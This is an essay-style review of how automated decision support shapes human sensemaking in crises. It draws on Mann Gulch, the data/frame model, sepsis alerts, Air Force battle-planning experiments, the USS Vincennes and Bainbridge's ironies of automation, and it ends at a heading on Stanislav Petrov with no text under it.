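# How automated decision support affects human sensemaking in crises

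## What sensemaking is and where decision support enters it

Automated decision support is technology that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or recommends an action, while a person formally makes the decision. Emergency doctors, dispatchers, pilots, disaster managers and military targeters all use it, often with only minutes or seconds to act. Before they can choose what to do, they have to work out what is going on. Researchers call this sensemaking. It involves fitting what one notices to an explanation and revising the explanation as events unfold. Much of the research on sensemaking builds on the case of a 1949 forest fire, where no one was using computers.

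### The fire at Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch, Montana. The organisational theorist Karl Weick (1993) retold their afternoon in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, drawing on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. The spotters on the aircraft expected the crew to have the fire under control by ten the next morning. Smokejumpers called this a "10:00 fire", and the crew landed believing they had one.

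It was 97 degrees Fahrenheit. The radio smashed on the ground when its parachute failed to open. The men met a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had fought the fire alone for four hours, then collected their supplies and ate. At about 5:10 p.m. they set off to surround the fire. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and disliked the thick forest there. He therefore told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew to the north side of the gulch and down towards the river. Dodge rejoined them at 5:40 and took the head of the line. Then he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was moving towards them.

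Dodge turned the men uphill. The slope was 76 percent, the grass was two and a half feet high, and thirty-foot flames were soon moving toward them at 610 feet a minute, about seven miles an hour. He yelled at the crew to drop their tools. Then he lit the grass ahead of them and told everyone to lie in the burned patch, where the main fire would have no fuel, but nobody did. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes. Sallee and Rumsey escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and the other thirteen men died.

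A cue is anything a person notices in a situation and takes as a sign of what is happening. Weick's account is largely a list of conflicting cues. The flames on the south slope looked intense. But Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat, and a crewman, David Navon, was taking photographs, which suggested that the fire was not serious. Later Dodge, the foreman, turned everyone away from the river, where they expected to be safe, for a reason only he had seen. Finally he lit a fire in what seemed to be their only escape route.

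The belief in a 10:00 fire is an example of a frame, which is the explanation or story a person currently uses to decide which facts matter and what they mean. Someone using that frame could make sense of the photographs but not the escape fire.

Weick's second theme is the crew's organisation. The leader of a smokejumper crew sizes up the fire and picks escape routes. The second in command walks at the rear, repeats the orders and checks that people have understood them. When Hellman, the second in command, went to the front, nobody did this at the rear, and the crew had a leader more used to carrying out orders than devising them. The gaps between the men widened. The command to drop tools weakened the crew further, since a firefighter without tools has some reason to doubt that he is still a firefighter. By the time Dodge pointed to his escape fire, the men no longer took his instructions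 as a foreman's orders, and one thought Dodge had "gone nuts". Weick argues that the loss of roles and the loss of meaning made each other worse, so the men lost their understanding of events and the means of rebuilding it.

Weick based his account on Maclean's book, and Maclean began collecting documents only in 1976, long after Dodge had died. When Maclean took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch, he found that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what followed. The time of the deaths is also in doubt, because the official 5:56 comes from Harrison's watch and another recovered watch read 5:42. The physical sequence is fairly solid, since Maclean checked the race between men and fire against mathematical models of how fires spread. Weick inferred what the dead men thought, and he often words it as inference. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog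 post about this literature, raises the worry that a large body of theory and practical advice depends on an analysis whose empirical accuracy is open to question.

*The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) extends Weick's analysis to an Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013. It focuses on enactment, Weick's term for the way people's own actions help create the situation they must then interpret. Dodge's escape fire is a good example, because he lit it and the crew then had to work out what it was.

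### The data/frame model

Weick explains how a group loses its understanding of events, but he says less about the steps by which one person forms an explanation and abandons it. The psychologist Gary Klein and several collaborators described those steps in the data/frame model. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) presented the model as a theory that might be useful for intelligent systems. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Institute, developed it in more detail from interviews with officers and accounts of incidents involving fire commanders, neonatal nurses and naval crews.

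The central claim is that people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data. A frame can be a story, a map or a script of how such events usually go, and it determines what a person counts as data. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* reprints at length some of Klein's cases, which make the steps easier to follow.

People adopt a frame based on one or two striking facts, which serve as anchors. Sieck and colleagues put the maximum at three or four. In one case, an army staff officer, Captain B., learned that two helicopters had collided during a night exercise. The only fact he had to explain it was the darkness, so he speculated that the pilots might have been wearing night-vision goggles and that one aircraft had drifted into the other.

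A person who has adopted a frame can elaborate it by using it to predict what else should be there and then looking for it. A young Marine sergeant watching a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover, and he reported a tank. A brigadier general saw the same tank, but his frame included the knowledge that tanks seldom operate alone, so he searched the positions from which a second tank would cover the first. He found it and went on in the same way until he had located a whole camouflaged company and its logistics post.

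Questioning starts when something violates the expectations the frame has set up. A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was caring for a premature baby who was, as far as anyone knew, doing well. When the mother came to hold her, the baby barely responded, and her arm dropped back onto the bed after the nurse lifted it. The monitors and the blood pressure were normal. The nurse's doubt came from knowing how this baby usually behaved.

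A person who meets such a fact can still keep the frame by explaining the fact away. At about four o'clock the nurse found a large amount of undigested food in the baby's stomach and thought the feed might not have settled because the mother had been holding the baby. Sieck and colleagues call such arguments knowledge shields. They are often correct, since a single odd reading may well be a bad reading. They become dangerous when they pile up and the person keeps a frame they should have abandoned, an error known as fixation. At Mann Gulch, Navon's picture-taking served as a knowledge shield for everyone who saw it.

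Comparing means holding two frames at once and looking for facts that would tell them apart. In Commoncog's reading, the nurse had both "the baby is fine" and "the baby has sepsis" in mind. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows itself differently from one premature baby to another, so the nurse could not settle the question with a checklist. But the baby's skin was turning grey, her abdomen had swollen by two centimetres, and her breathing was stopping more often. By the time the laboratory confirmed an infection, the staff already knew the baby was in trouble. The nurse told this story after she knew the outcome, so hindsight may have made her suspicion look steadier than it was.

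When people replace a frame, they choose new anchors, retrieve facts that had seemed irrelevant, and reinterpret the rest. Their goals may change too. Captain B. gave up his first explanation of the collision for one about bad weather, then learned that the helicopters had been flying below the clouds. He also learned that the rearmost aircraft was carrying a load in a sling, which would have made it hard to slow down. That explained the collision, but such a clumsy aircraft should have been in the lead. A change in the wind had forced an unrehearsed approach with a U-turn, which put the sling load at the back. The aircraft's position, which didn't fit his previous explanation, became central to the final one.

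Sometimes a person drops a frame without having another to replace it. The person then gathers information and assembles an explanation from fragments of knowledge about cause and effect, which Sieck and colleagues call seeking a frame. The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch in 1949 had few such fragments. The escape fire became a known tactic only afterward, and they had perhaps a minute to invent it themselves.

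The activities follow no fixed order, and a person may repeat or skip some of them. This flexibility makes the model better at describing incidents than at predicting them. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for a more precise account of how each activity works. They also found mixed evidence on whether expertise protects people from fixation. More experienced officers asked better questions about anomalies but were also more confident.

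### Sensemaking, decision-making and situation awareness

Decision-making is choosing between courses of action. Sensemaking is working out what the situation is, and therefore which courses of action are worth considering. Weick argues from Mann Gulch that organisations can be good at deciding and still fail, because until people know what they face "there is nothing to decide". The nurse's case is a less extreme example. The decision is when to feed the baby next if she is fine, but how soon to start treatment if she has sepsis, and then even a perfect decision about feeding would not help her.

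In practice, understanding a situation and deciding what to do about it overlap. Comes (2026) stresses in *Sensemaking AI* that objectives and preferences shift as people's understanding of a crisis shifts, which does not fit the textbook sequence of stating a problem and then solving it. But experts seem to separate the two activities more than novices do. In the study by Sieck and colleagues, experienced officers tried to understand a situation before they drew up actions.

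Situation awareness is a related idea used in much of the research on pilots and other operators. The engineer Mica Endsley's model divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A firefighter might perceive flames on the opposite slope, comprehend that the wind could carry them across, and project that they will reach the path within ten minutes.

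In a 1995 passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, Endsley defined situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the processes that produce it. Sensemaking is one of those processes, usually a deliberate one that begins with a surprise, so a pilot on a routine flight can have excellent situation awareness while doing very little sensemaking. An investigator can measure the pilot's awareness at a given moment by asking where the other aircraft are, but studying the pilot's sensemaking requires following how the pilot's explanation changed over time. The boundary between the two is contested. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley answers critics of her model and discusses sensemaking among the newer alternatives to it.

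### Where machines come in

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

| Stage | What the machine does | A present-day system |
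|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects or sorts raw observations | ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than a thousand cameras that stream pictures of fire-prone country |
| Analysing information | Infers what the observations mean | The sepsis model of Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, which computes a risk score from a patient's records |
| Selecting an action | Proposes or chooses a response | TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, when it tells a pilot to climb or descend |
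| Carrying out the action | Executes the response | The autopilot on some Airbus aircraft, which can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself |

Products often cover several stages. A camera system that marks smoke in its pictures both acquires information and analyzes it. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which points out a nearby aircraft that may come too close and leaves the response to the pilot. This is a status display, which shows what the system detects or infers. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb or descend. This is a recommendation display, which presents an action to take or a conclusion to draw.

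Engineers often describe how far the choice of action is automated with a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan's work on underwater vehicles in the 1970s. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out only if a person approves, which is usually called having a human in the loop. One step higher, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it acts on its own and takes no input from the person.

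Each stage affects a different part of the data/frame model. Automated acquisition affects which facts can become cues. Automated analysis supplies a frame, or at least a strong anchor for one. For example, a high sepsis score makes a doctor think of infection before seeing the patient. A recommended action can come without a frame, which is an advantage when two aircraft are closing and the pilot has seconds to act, but may be a handicap when the person has to judge whether the recommendation suits the case.

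The two models fit together only roughly. Parasuraman and colleagues arranged their functions as a sequence that runs from information to action. Sieck and colleagues contrast their model with accounts of that kind because, in their view, a person has no data until some frame has picked them out. Whoever decides where a camera points, or which fields of a medical record a model reads, has already applied a frame. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, raise a more practical objection. They agree with the engineer David Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real life. The four stages are still convenient for describing where a machine acts, but they are a poor guide to how the person working with it thinks.

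Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing part of it, and that it can create new demands for coordination. Comes takes this further, arguing that a system that filters and ranks information shapes what people notice, ignore and find important even before it recommends anything. Her argument is theoretical and does not establish how large the effect is or whether it is harmful.

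Automation bias means relying on a decision support system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor who sees a low sepsis score and skips the examination shows this bias even if the patient turns out to be well. The bias can lead to two kinds of error, which later experiments counted separately. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's limp arm because no monitor sounded an alarm. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available evidence contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down the left engine on a computer's advice while the gauges show a fire in the right one.

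Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or neglect correct output. After a week of false alarms, a dispatcher may dismiss an alert that correctly identifies a cardiac arrest. The same can happen with human advice, as at Mann Gulch, where Dodge's advice was right but nobody took it. An investigator can distinguish under-reliance from sound scepticism only after learning whether the advice was correct, which the person deciding whether to accept it does not yet know.

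## The case that fast machine interpretation improves crisis decisions

Some military officers, doctors and psychologists want machines to do more of the interpreting in a crisis. They argue that a crisis produces more information than people can read and that stress narrows people's attention. Under time pressure, people tend to settle on an early explanation and keep it. A machine can read everything that reaches it and apply the same standard to every case, which removes some of the error. If it detects trouble earlier than a person would, the person also has more time to respond.

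US Air Force officers use "decision advantage" to mean making better decisions faster than an opponent. Colonel Jonathan Zall, quoted in the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), expects it to come from "fusing operator judgment with AI speed". Suchi Saria, a Johns Hopkins University researcher whose team built a sepsis alert, said "We're seeing lives saved" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022). Psychologists who compare human judgement with statistical rules care less about speed. They think a rule would often do better even when the person has plenty of time.

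### Overload and stress

Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management system, sat at a battle manager's screen during a 2025 exercise and called the experience "eye-opening" because of the amount of incoming information, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Disaster responders have a similar problem with social media. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes filtering and processing all of it in time as virtually impossible.

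Yet the same crisis can leave people short of the facts they need most. In the records of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic that Paulus and colleagues used, up to 60 percent of the values describing health facilities and their capacity were missing, and reading the records faster would not supply them.

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which LeBlanc and colleagues put paramedics through a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out the well-rehearsed steps on their checklists, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. The 25 American ambulance clinicians Hou and colleagues interviewed similarly described tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training".

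So stress seems to leave drilled actions intact and impair the parts of the job closest to sensemaking, which are the parts that supporters of fast machine interpretation would automate. But stress may sharpen attention in people who think they have the resources to cope with an emergency.

### What crisis analysts did with biased data

Paulus, Comes and colleagues tested whether experienced people correct a flawed picture when given the means. In January 2020 they brought 21 practitioners, from organisations such as the Red Cross and MapAction, and three students to The Hague. Working in three groups, the participants had to respond to an invented epidemic and decide where to put a limited number of treatment centres.

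The researchers adapted real Ebola records and hid the worst-hit district in each country by splitting its cases among the analysts' files. In one country, the district of Niprusxem had 310 cases over four months, more than any other. One analyst's file contained only the five from the first month. Even the month with the most cases had only 160, fewer than the four-month totals of four other districts. The analysts had to merge their files to see where the epidemic was worst.

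The three groups had two and a half hours. All three noticed that their infection figures differed, and one group told the others. But every group ended up using a single member's data. Sometimes one person uploaded a file to a shared folder and everyone else worked from it. Nobody noticed that only one member of each group had the figures for hospital beds.

Decision-makers then joined the analysts for an hour. They asked the right questions, including whether the data were trustworthy, and an analyst admitted that group members had been working with different datasets. But nobody insisted on fixing the problem, and the discussion moved on to where the centres should go, with one decision-maker saying that "indecision kills."

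Finally, the researchers offered ten more datasets, each with a one-sentence summary. Five supported the participants' choice of priority district and five counted against it. The 17 people in this analysis requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011).

This is decent evidence that experienced people can keep an early explanation even when they know its basis is weak. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the experiment was small and had no comparison group working without time pressure. There may also be another reason for the choice of datasets. One supporting summary reported that many health workers in the district were infected, and a responder might want that file simply to help deal with the problem.

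No AI took part in the experiment. A simple program could have merged the files in seconds, but only if someone had given it all of them. With just the shared folder, it would have made the same mistake as the analysts. Paulus and colleagues draw the related conclusion that systems that recommend how to allocate resources have to account for bias in both the data and their users.

### Statistical rules against human judgement

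The claim that machines apply a more reliable standard has a longer history. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of combining the same facts about a case. In the clinical method, a person considers the facts informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, so the same facts always produce the same conclusion.

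Four years later Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies comparing the two methods on questions of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical judgement did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were roughly equal.

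A rule's consistency can explain this kind of advantage. Suppose a patient's true risk of a complication is 30 percent, and three doctors estimate it at 10, 30 and 50 percent. Their average is right, but their individual estimates have an average squared error of about 267. A rule that gives 45 percent for every such patient is always 15 points too high, but its squared error is only 225. A mediocre rule can therefore be more accurate than individual doctors whose estimates are right on average. However, the rule makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas three doctors who compare notes may cancel out each other's errors.

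Rules also can't account for facts that nobody built into them. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula may predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The neonatal nurse noticed a fact of this kind, the baby's limp arm, which no monitor recorded. Defenders of rules accept such exceptions, but reply that people see them far too often and overrule good formulas for poor reasons.

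This research applies less to crises with too few past cases to build a rule from. The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch, for example, had no record of previous escape fires to consult. Grove and colleagues also mainly tested whether people or rules predict better, whereas a doctor using a decision support system sees the rule's answer and can reject it. In a later meta-analysis of people working with AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

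### Earlier warning of sepsis

The case for fast machine interpretation is much stronger for sepsis than for a forest fire. About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis every year and more than 250,000 die, so developers have plenty of past cases to learn from. Patients are also more likely to survive when doctors catch it early.

Saria's team built TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, which monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 health care providers at five sites used it over two years in more than 760,000 encounters with patients. Over 17,000 of those patients developed sepsis.

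The team's comparison of deaths, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Staff had to evaluate each alert and confirm it if they agreed. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. That is about one death fewer for every 30 patients, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

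But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a prompt or slow response. A ward that confirms alerts quickly may have more staff, who may also do other things better. Doctors may also be slower to confirm sepsis in patients with confusing symptoms, who might fare worse anyway. The researchers could adjust only for the differences in their records.

Even if the prompt response did save lives, the comparison does not show how much TREWS contributed, because every patient in it had triggered an alert. Measuring the alert's benefit would require similar patients whose doctors never received one. Saria's statement about lives saved therefore goes further than this design supports, and she has a commercial interest in the system through Bayesian Health, a company she founded. The study does make it plausible that a warning helps when someone acts on it quickly.

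More recent work on ambulance crews reports clinicians' hopes for AI rather than measured results. In interviews by Hou and colleagues (2026), clinicians thought AI might improve triage, coordination and training, but they worried about its reliability, its effect on their professional autonomy and its grasp of context. Claims about environmental emergencies are broader. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) concludes that AI can "sharpen our decision-making", but it covers sustainability research rather than the performance of warning systems, and Google DeepMind partly funded it.

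### Attack plans in seconds

In 2025 the Air Force tested the case for speed more directly in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools and compared them with human crews.

At DASH 2, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that would choose the best available weapon for a target someone had already identified. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and the U.S. Department of War reported that they were about as accurate as people. By General Claude's account, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. He said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

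Both accounts may be correct, because the human plans had errors too. In DASH 3, later that year, human crews took around 19 minutes to produce their plans, and only 48 percent were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said that the best machine solutions reached 97 percent viability and that his team had seen no hallucinations. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own article on the experiment, reports these figures, and Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts them with the subtle errors in earlier tests.

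The gap between 48 and 97 percent is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. Comparing the best tools with the best crew, or the average tool with typical crews, would have been fairer. Henley does not report how many plans the experiment produced or who judged them. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand, which makes it hard to tell whether the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described.

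Another problem with using DASH as evidence for machine interpretation is that the DASH 2 tools started from an identified target and proposed what to do about it. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the tools automated action selection. If a crew had mistaken an airliner for a fighter, the tools would have given them good plans for attacking it and left the mistake uncorrected.

The tools may also bring back the overload they were supposed to relieve. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read that many, so either another machine has to rank them or the commander looks at only the first few. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the tools' output as "80% solutions" and treated it as a starting point.

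### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship shot down the airliner with two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

For people who favour machine interpretation, the Vincennes is a case in which the crew got facts wrong that the machine had right. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft and recorded its sensor data. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) recounts that the tapes showed the airliner climbing from take-off onward. Five crew members at separate consoles described it as descending, as an attacking fighter might. At least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without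 Blame*. Time's headline, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, reflects how the press understood the first leaked findings.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, American analysts thought Iran might have armed the fighters to strike ships. Then a crewman detected a military transponder code and announced that the contact was an F-14. His equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, and he had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, so the code may have come from another aircraft.

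In the terms of the data/frame model, the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 became the crew's frame. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, thought that the officer reporting the altitude had unconsciously tried to "make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Advocates of fast machine interpretation conclude that a system should detect that an aircraft is climbing and report this directly to the captain, without relying on frightened people to read the numbers.

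Others put more of the blame on the displays. Captain Will Rogers was probably watching large screens that did not show speed and altitude, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the same problem in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He accepted that the sensors had been accurate, but he wanted the Navy to consider marking contacts as "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. He also thought the vital data should appear in one place so that officers would not have to switch between screens.

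These changes would automate a little of the analysis, so they partly support the case for machine interpretation. But Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, and it never identified this one as an airliner. The crew misread measurements on a status display rather than rejecting a machine's correct conclusion.

Crowe doubted that the altitude reports determined Rogers's decision to fire. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and that decision. By then Rogers was facing an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading towards his ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe thought it could have attacked even from its true altitude. If he was right, better altitude information might not have saved the airliner. But Crowe was not a detached judge. He had initially told the public that the plane was diving and flying outside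 its normal corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted him.

It is also possible that the crew read their screens correctly. Rogers, whose reputation was at stake, later quoted a Navy medical team that found it "highly implausible" for five people to make the same perceptual error. Crowe had already noted that the five might not have reached their conclusions independently. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who wrote a master's thesis with Rogers's cooperation in 1992, believed that Aegis had swapped the track numbers of the airliner and a descending American A-6 attack aircraft. Roberts leaves the dispute open. If Dotterway was right, the crew were reading the altitude of the wrong aircraft, and the indicator Crowe proposed would also have shown "descending".

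## The case that machine interpretation displaces human sensemaking

If Dotterway was right about the Vincennes, the crew had only minutes to notice that Aegis had confused two aircraft. Critics of machine interpretation expect more cases like this. They argue that when a machine interprets a situation, people no longer do the work that would have helped them understand it, yet they are still expected to notice when the machine is wrong. *AI, Automated Systems and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), an Australian National University report on decisions to go to war, lists both concerns: machines may displace human judgement, and people who accept computer output without question may stop using their own expertise and fail to maintain it.

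### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and airliner cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who thought operators were unreliable automated whatever they knew how to automate. This left operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually included watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill. When experienced operators change the output of a process, they make few adjustments and it moves smoothly to the new level. Novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. The skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has only been watching the controller may perform like a novice. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether a swinging gauge is due to a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

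Operators' knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also gain this knowledge mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing today. Those who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. They built up a set of predictions and decisions about it, which is close to what the data/frame model calls a frame. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to build one. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for this difficulty of understanding and taking over a task that a system has been handling. The problem is worse because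 machines tend to hand over when something has gone wrong and the operator needs more skill and information than usual.

Monitoring the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

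Bainbridge argued that operators have "an impossible task" when they must check a computer that engineers installed because it can weigh more factors faster than a person. Nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same intuition that the engineers considered inadequate.

The planning tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments come close to this description, because they produce plans in seconds, faster than any staff can work through them. But checking a plan can be much easier than writing one. An officer may see at a glance that an aircraft lacks the fuel to reach its target, even if finding a better plan would take an hour. Checking is closer to impossible when the machine reports what is happening, because it may require gathering the evidence again.

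Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on reasoning, and the experiments it cites have mixed results. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. In aircraft emergencies they reported planning more, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation can make room for sensemaking when it takes over a task other than the one the person needs to think about.

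Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. But she expected the best automated systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

### Goals that change during a crisis

The operators Bainbridge described at least knew what the plant was supposed to produce. In a crisis, people may not know what to aim for until they understand more about what is happening.

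Suppose an agency uses a program to place treatment centres where they will reach the most reported cases of a disease. A week later, its staff learn that families are hiding sick relatives because they are afraid of the centres. The agency may now care less about distance and more about gaining people's trust, so even a perfect solution to the original problem would no longer meet its needs.

Comes describes the human process as a cycle in which people interpret events, coordinate with one another and decide. Their decisions change the situation and the information they receive, so they have to interpret the situation again, and their goals may change each time. She contrasts this with an "optimisation cascade", in which AI systems gather and analyse data, choose the option that scores best on a predetermined measure and carry it out, without anyone checking whether the measure still makes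 sense. Comes offers the cascade as an extreme illustration, and many real systems automate much less. The sepsis alert TREWS, for example, leaves staff to evaluate the patient and choose the treatment.

The agency can change the measure and run the program again only if someone notices that the measure is wrong, which is where Comes's point about filtering matters. If the system ranks incoming reports by their relevance to the old goal, the news about frightened families may end up near the bottom because it contains no case numbers. The agency's managers could make every decision themselves and still never see the fact that would have changed their goal. Their earlier decisions can make this worse, since an agency that sends most of its teams to one district will get most of its next reports from there.

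The contrast fits traditional optimisation software better than current language models. A user can give a language model a new goal mid-conversation, and the model can suggest that the old one was mistaken. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that AI can affect how people interpret their purposes and question their assumptions. If so, machines need a fixed goal less than Comes suggests, but they may have even more influence over what people consider relevant.

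Comes also reviewed research on human-centred AI, which is intended to support people rather than replace them. Her search in February 2025 found 419 articles, of which she kept 101. Sixty-six were about one AI supporting one person. Only 22 involved several people: 13 covered human-AI teams and nine a single system with many users. Explainability appeared in 45 papers, while only about a dozen discussed control. None discussed agency, control and autonomy together.

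She concludes that the field has largely neglected how groups interpret events together, especially under time pressure. This is a serious gap in the study of crises. At Mann Gulch, for example, the crew's roles broke down along with its understanding of the fire, and researchers could not observe that kind of breakdown by studying one person using one screen.

Comes sorted the papers alone, so another reader might have classified some of them differently. A bigger limitation is that she searched for the label "human-centred AI", which much of the older research on cockpits and control rooms does not use. The review therefore shows a gap in one field but doesn't establish whether AI damages group sensemaking.

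### The intuition of commanders

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar argument about military command. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz described *coup d'œil* as the ability to quickly grasp the truth of a confusing situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves. An officer who keeps accepting a machine's recommendations gets less of that practice and may come to accept them out of habit.

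Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that an officer who relies on a language model may approve a decision without having understood it. An officer applying military doctrine has to interpret it for the circumstances, and that effort makes the judgement the officer's own. A language model can supply a yes or no without the officer doing any of this work.

Bainbridge had a similar concern about the next generation of plant operators. Today's generals developed their judgement before these tools existed, but cadets may use them throughout their careers.

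Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on similar models lose the variety of thinking that helps them recognise deception or surprise. This could matter even if the model is good. Suppose three commanders each have a 10 percent chance of falling for a decoy, and their mistakes are independent. The decoy will fool all three only 0.1 percent of the time. If they all follow a model that mistakes the decoy for a real target 5 percent of the time, each commander is fooled half as often, but the chance that all three are fooled rises to 5 percent.

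Real commanders are less independent than the calculation assumes. They attend the same academies, read the same doctrine, and listen to one another. Even without a shared AI model, the five crew members on the Vincennes agreed that the airliner was descending. The calculation therefore exaggerates how much variety an army would lose by sharing a model, although an enemy who found a weakness in that model could exploit it repeatedly.

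Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time in high-stakes settings, even when the recommendations were wrong. There is some evidence that future officers defer less than other people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target identification task. The cadets made an initial choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education.

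The cadets were volunteers who typically spent about 12 minutes on a survey, and Kahn and colleagues could not establish that military training caused the difference. A survey that short also could not show what years of using AI would do to an officer's intuition. The result is still evidence against the idea that soldiers are especially inclined to obey machines. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat could even welcome it, because they want academies to teach officers to challenge AI.

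### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

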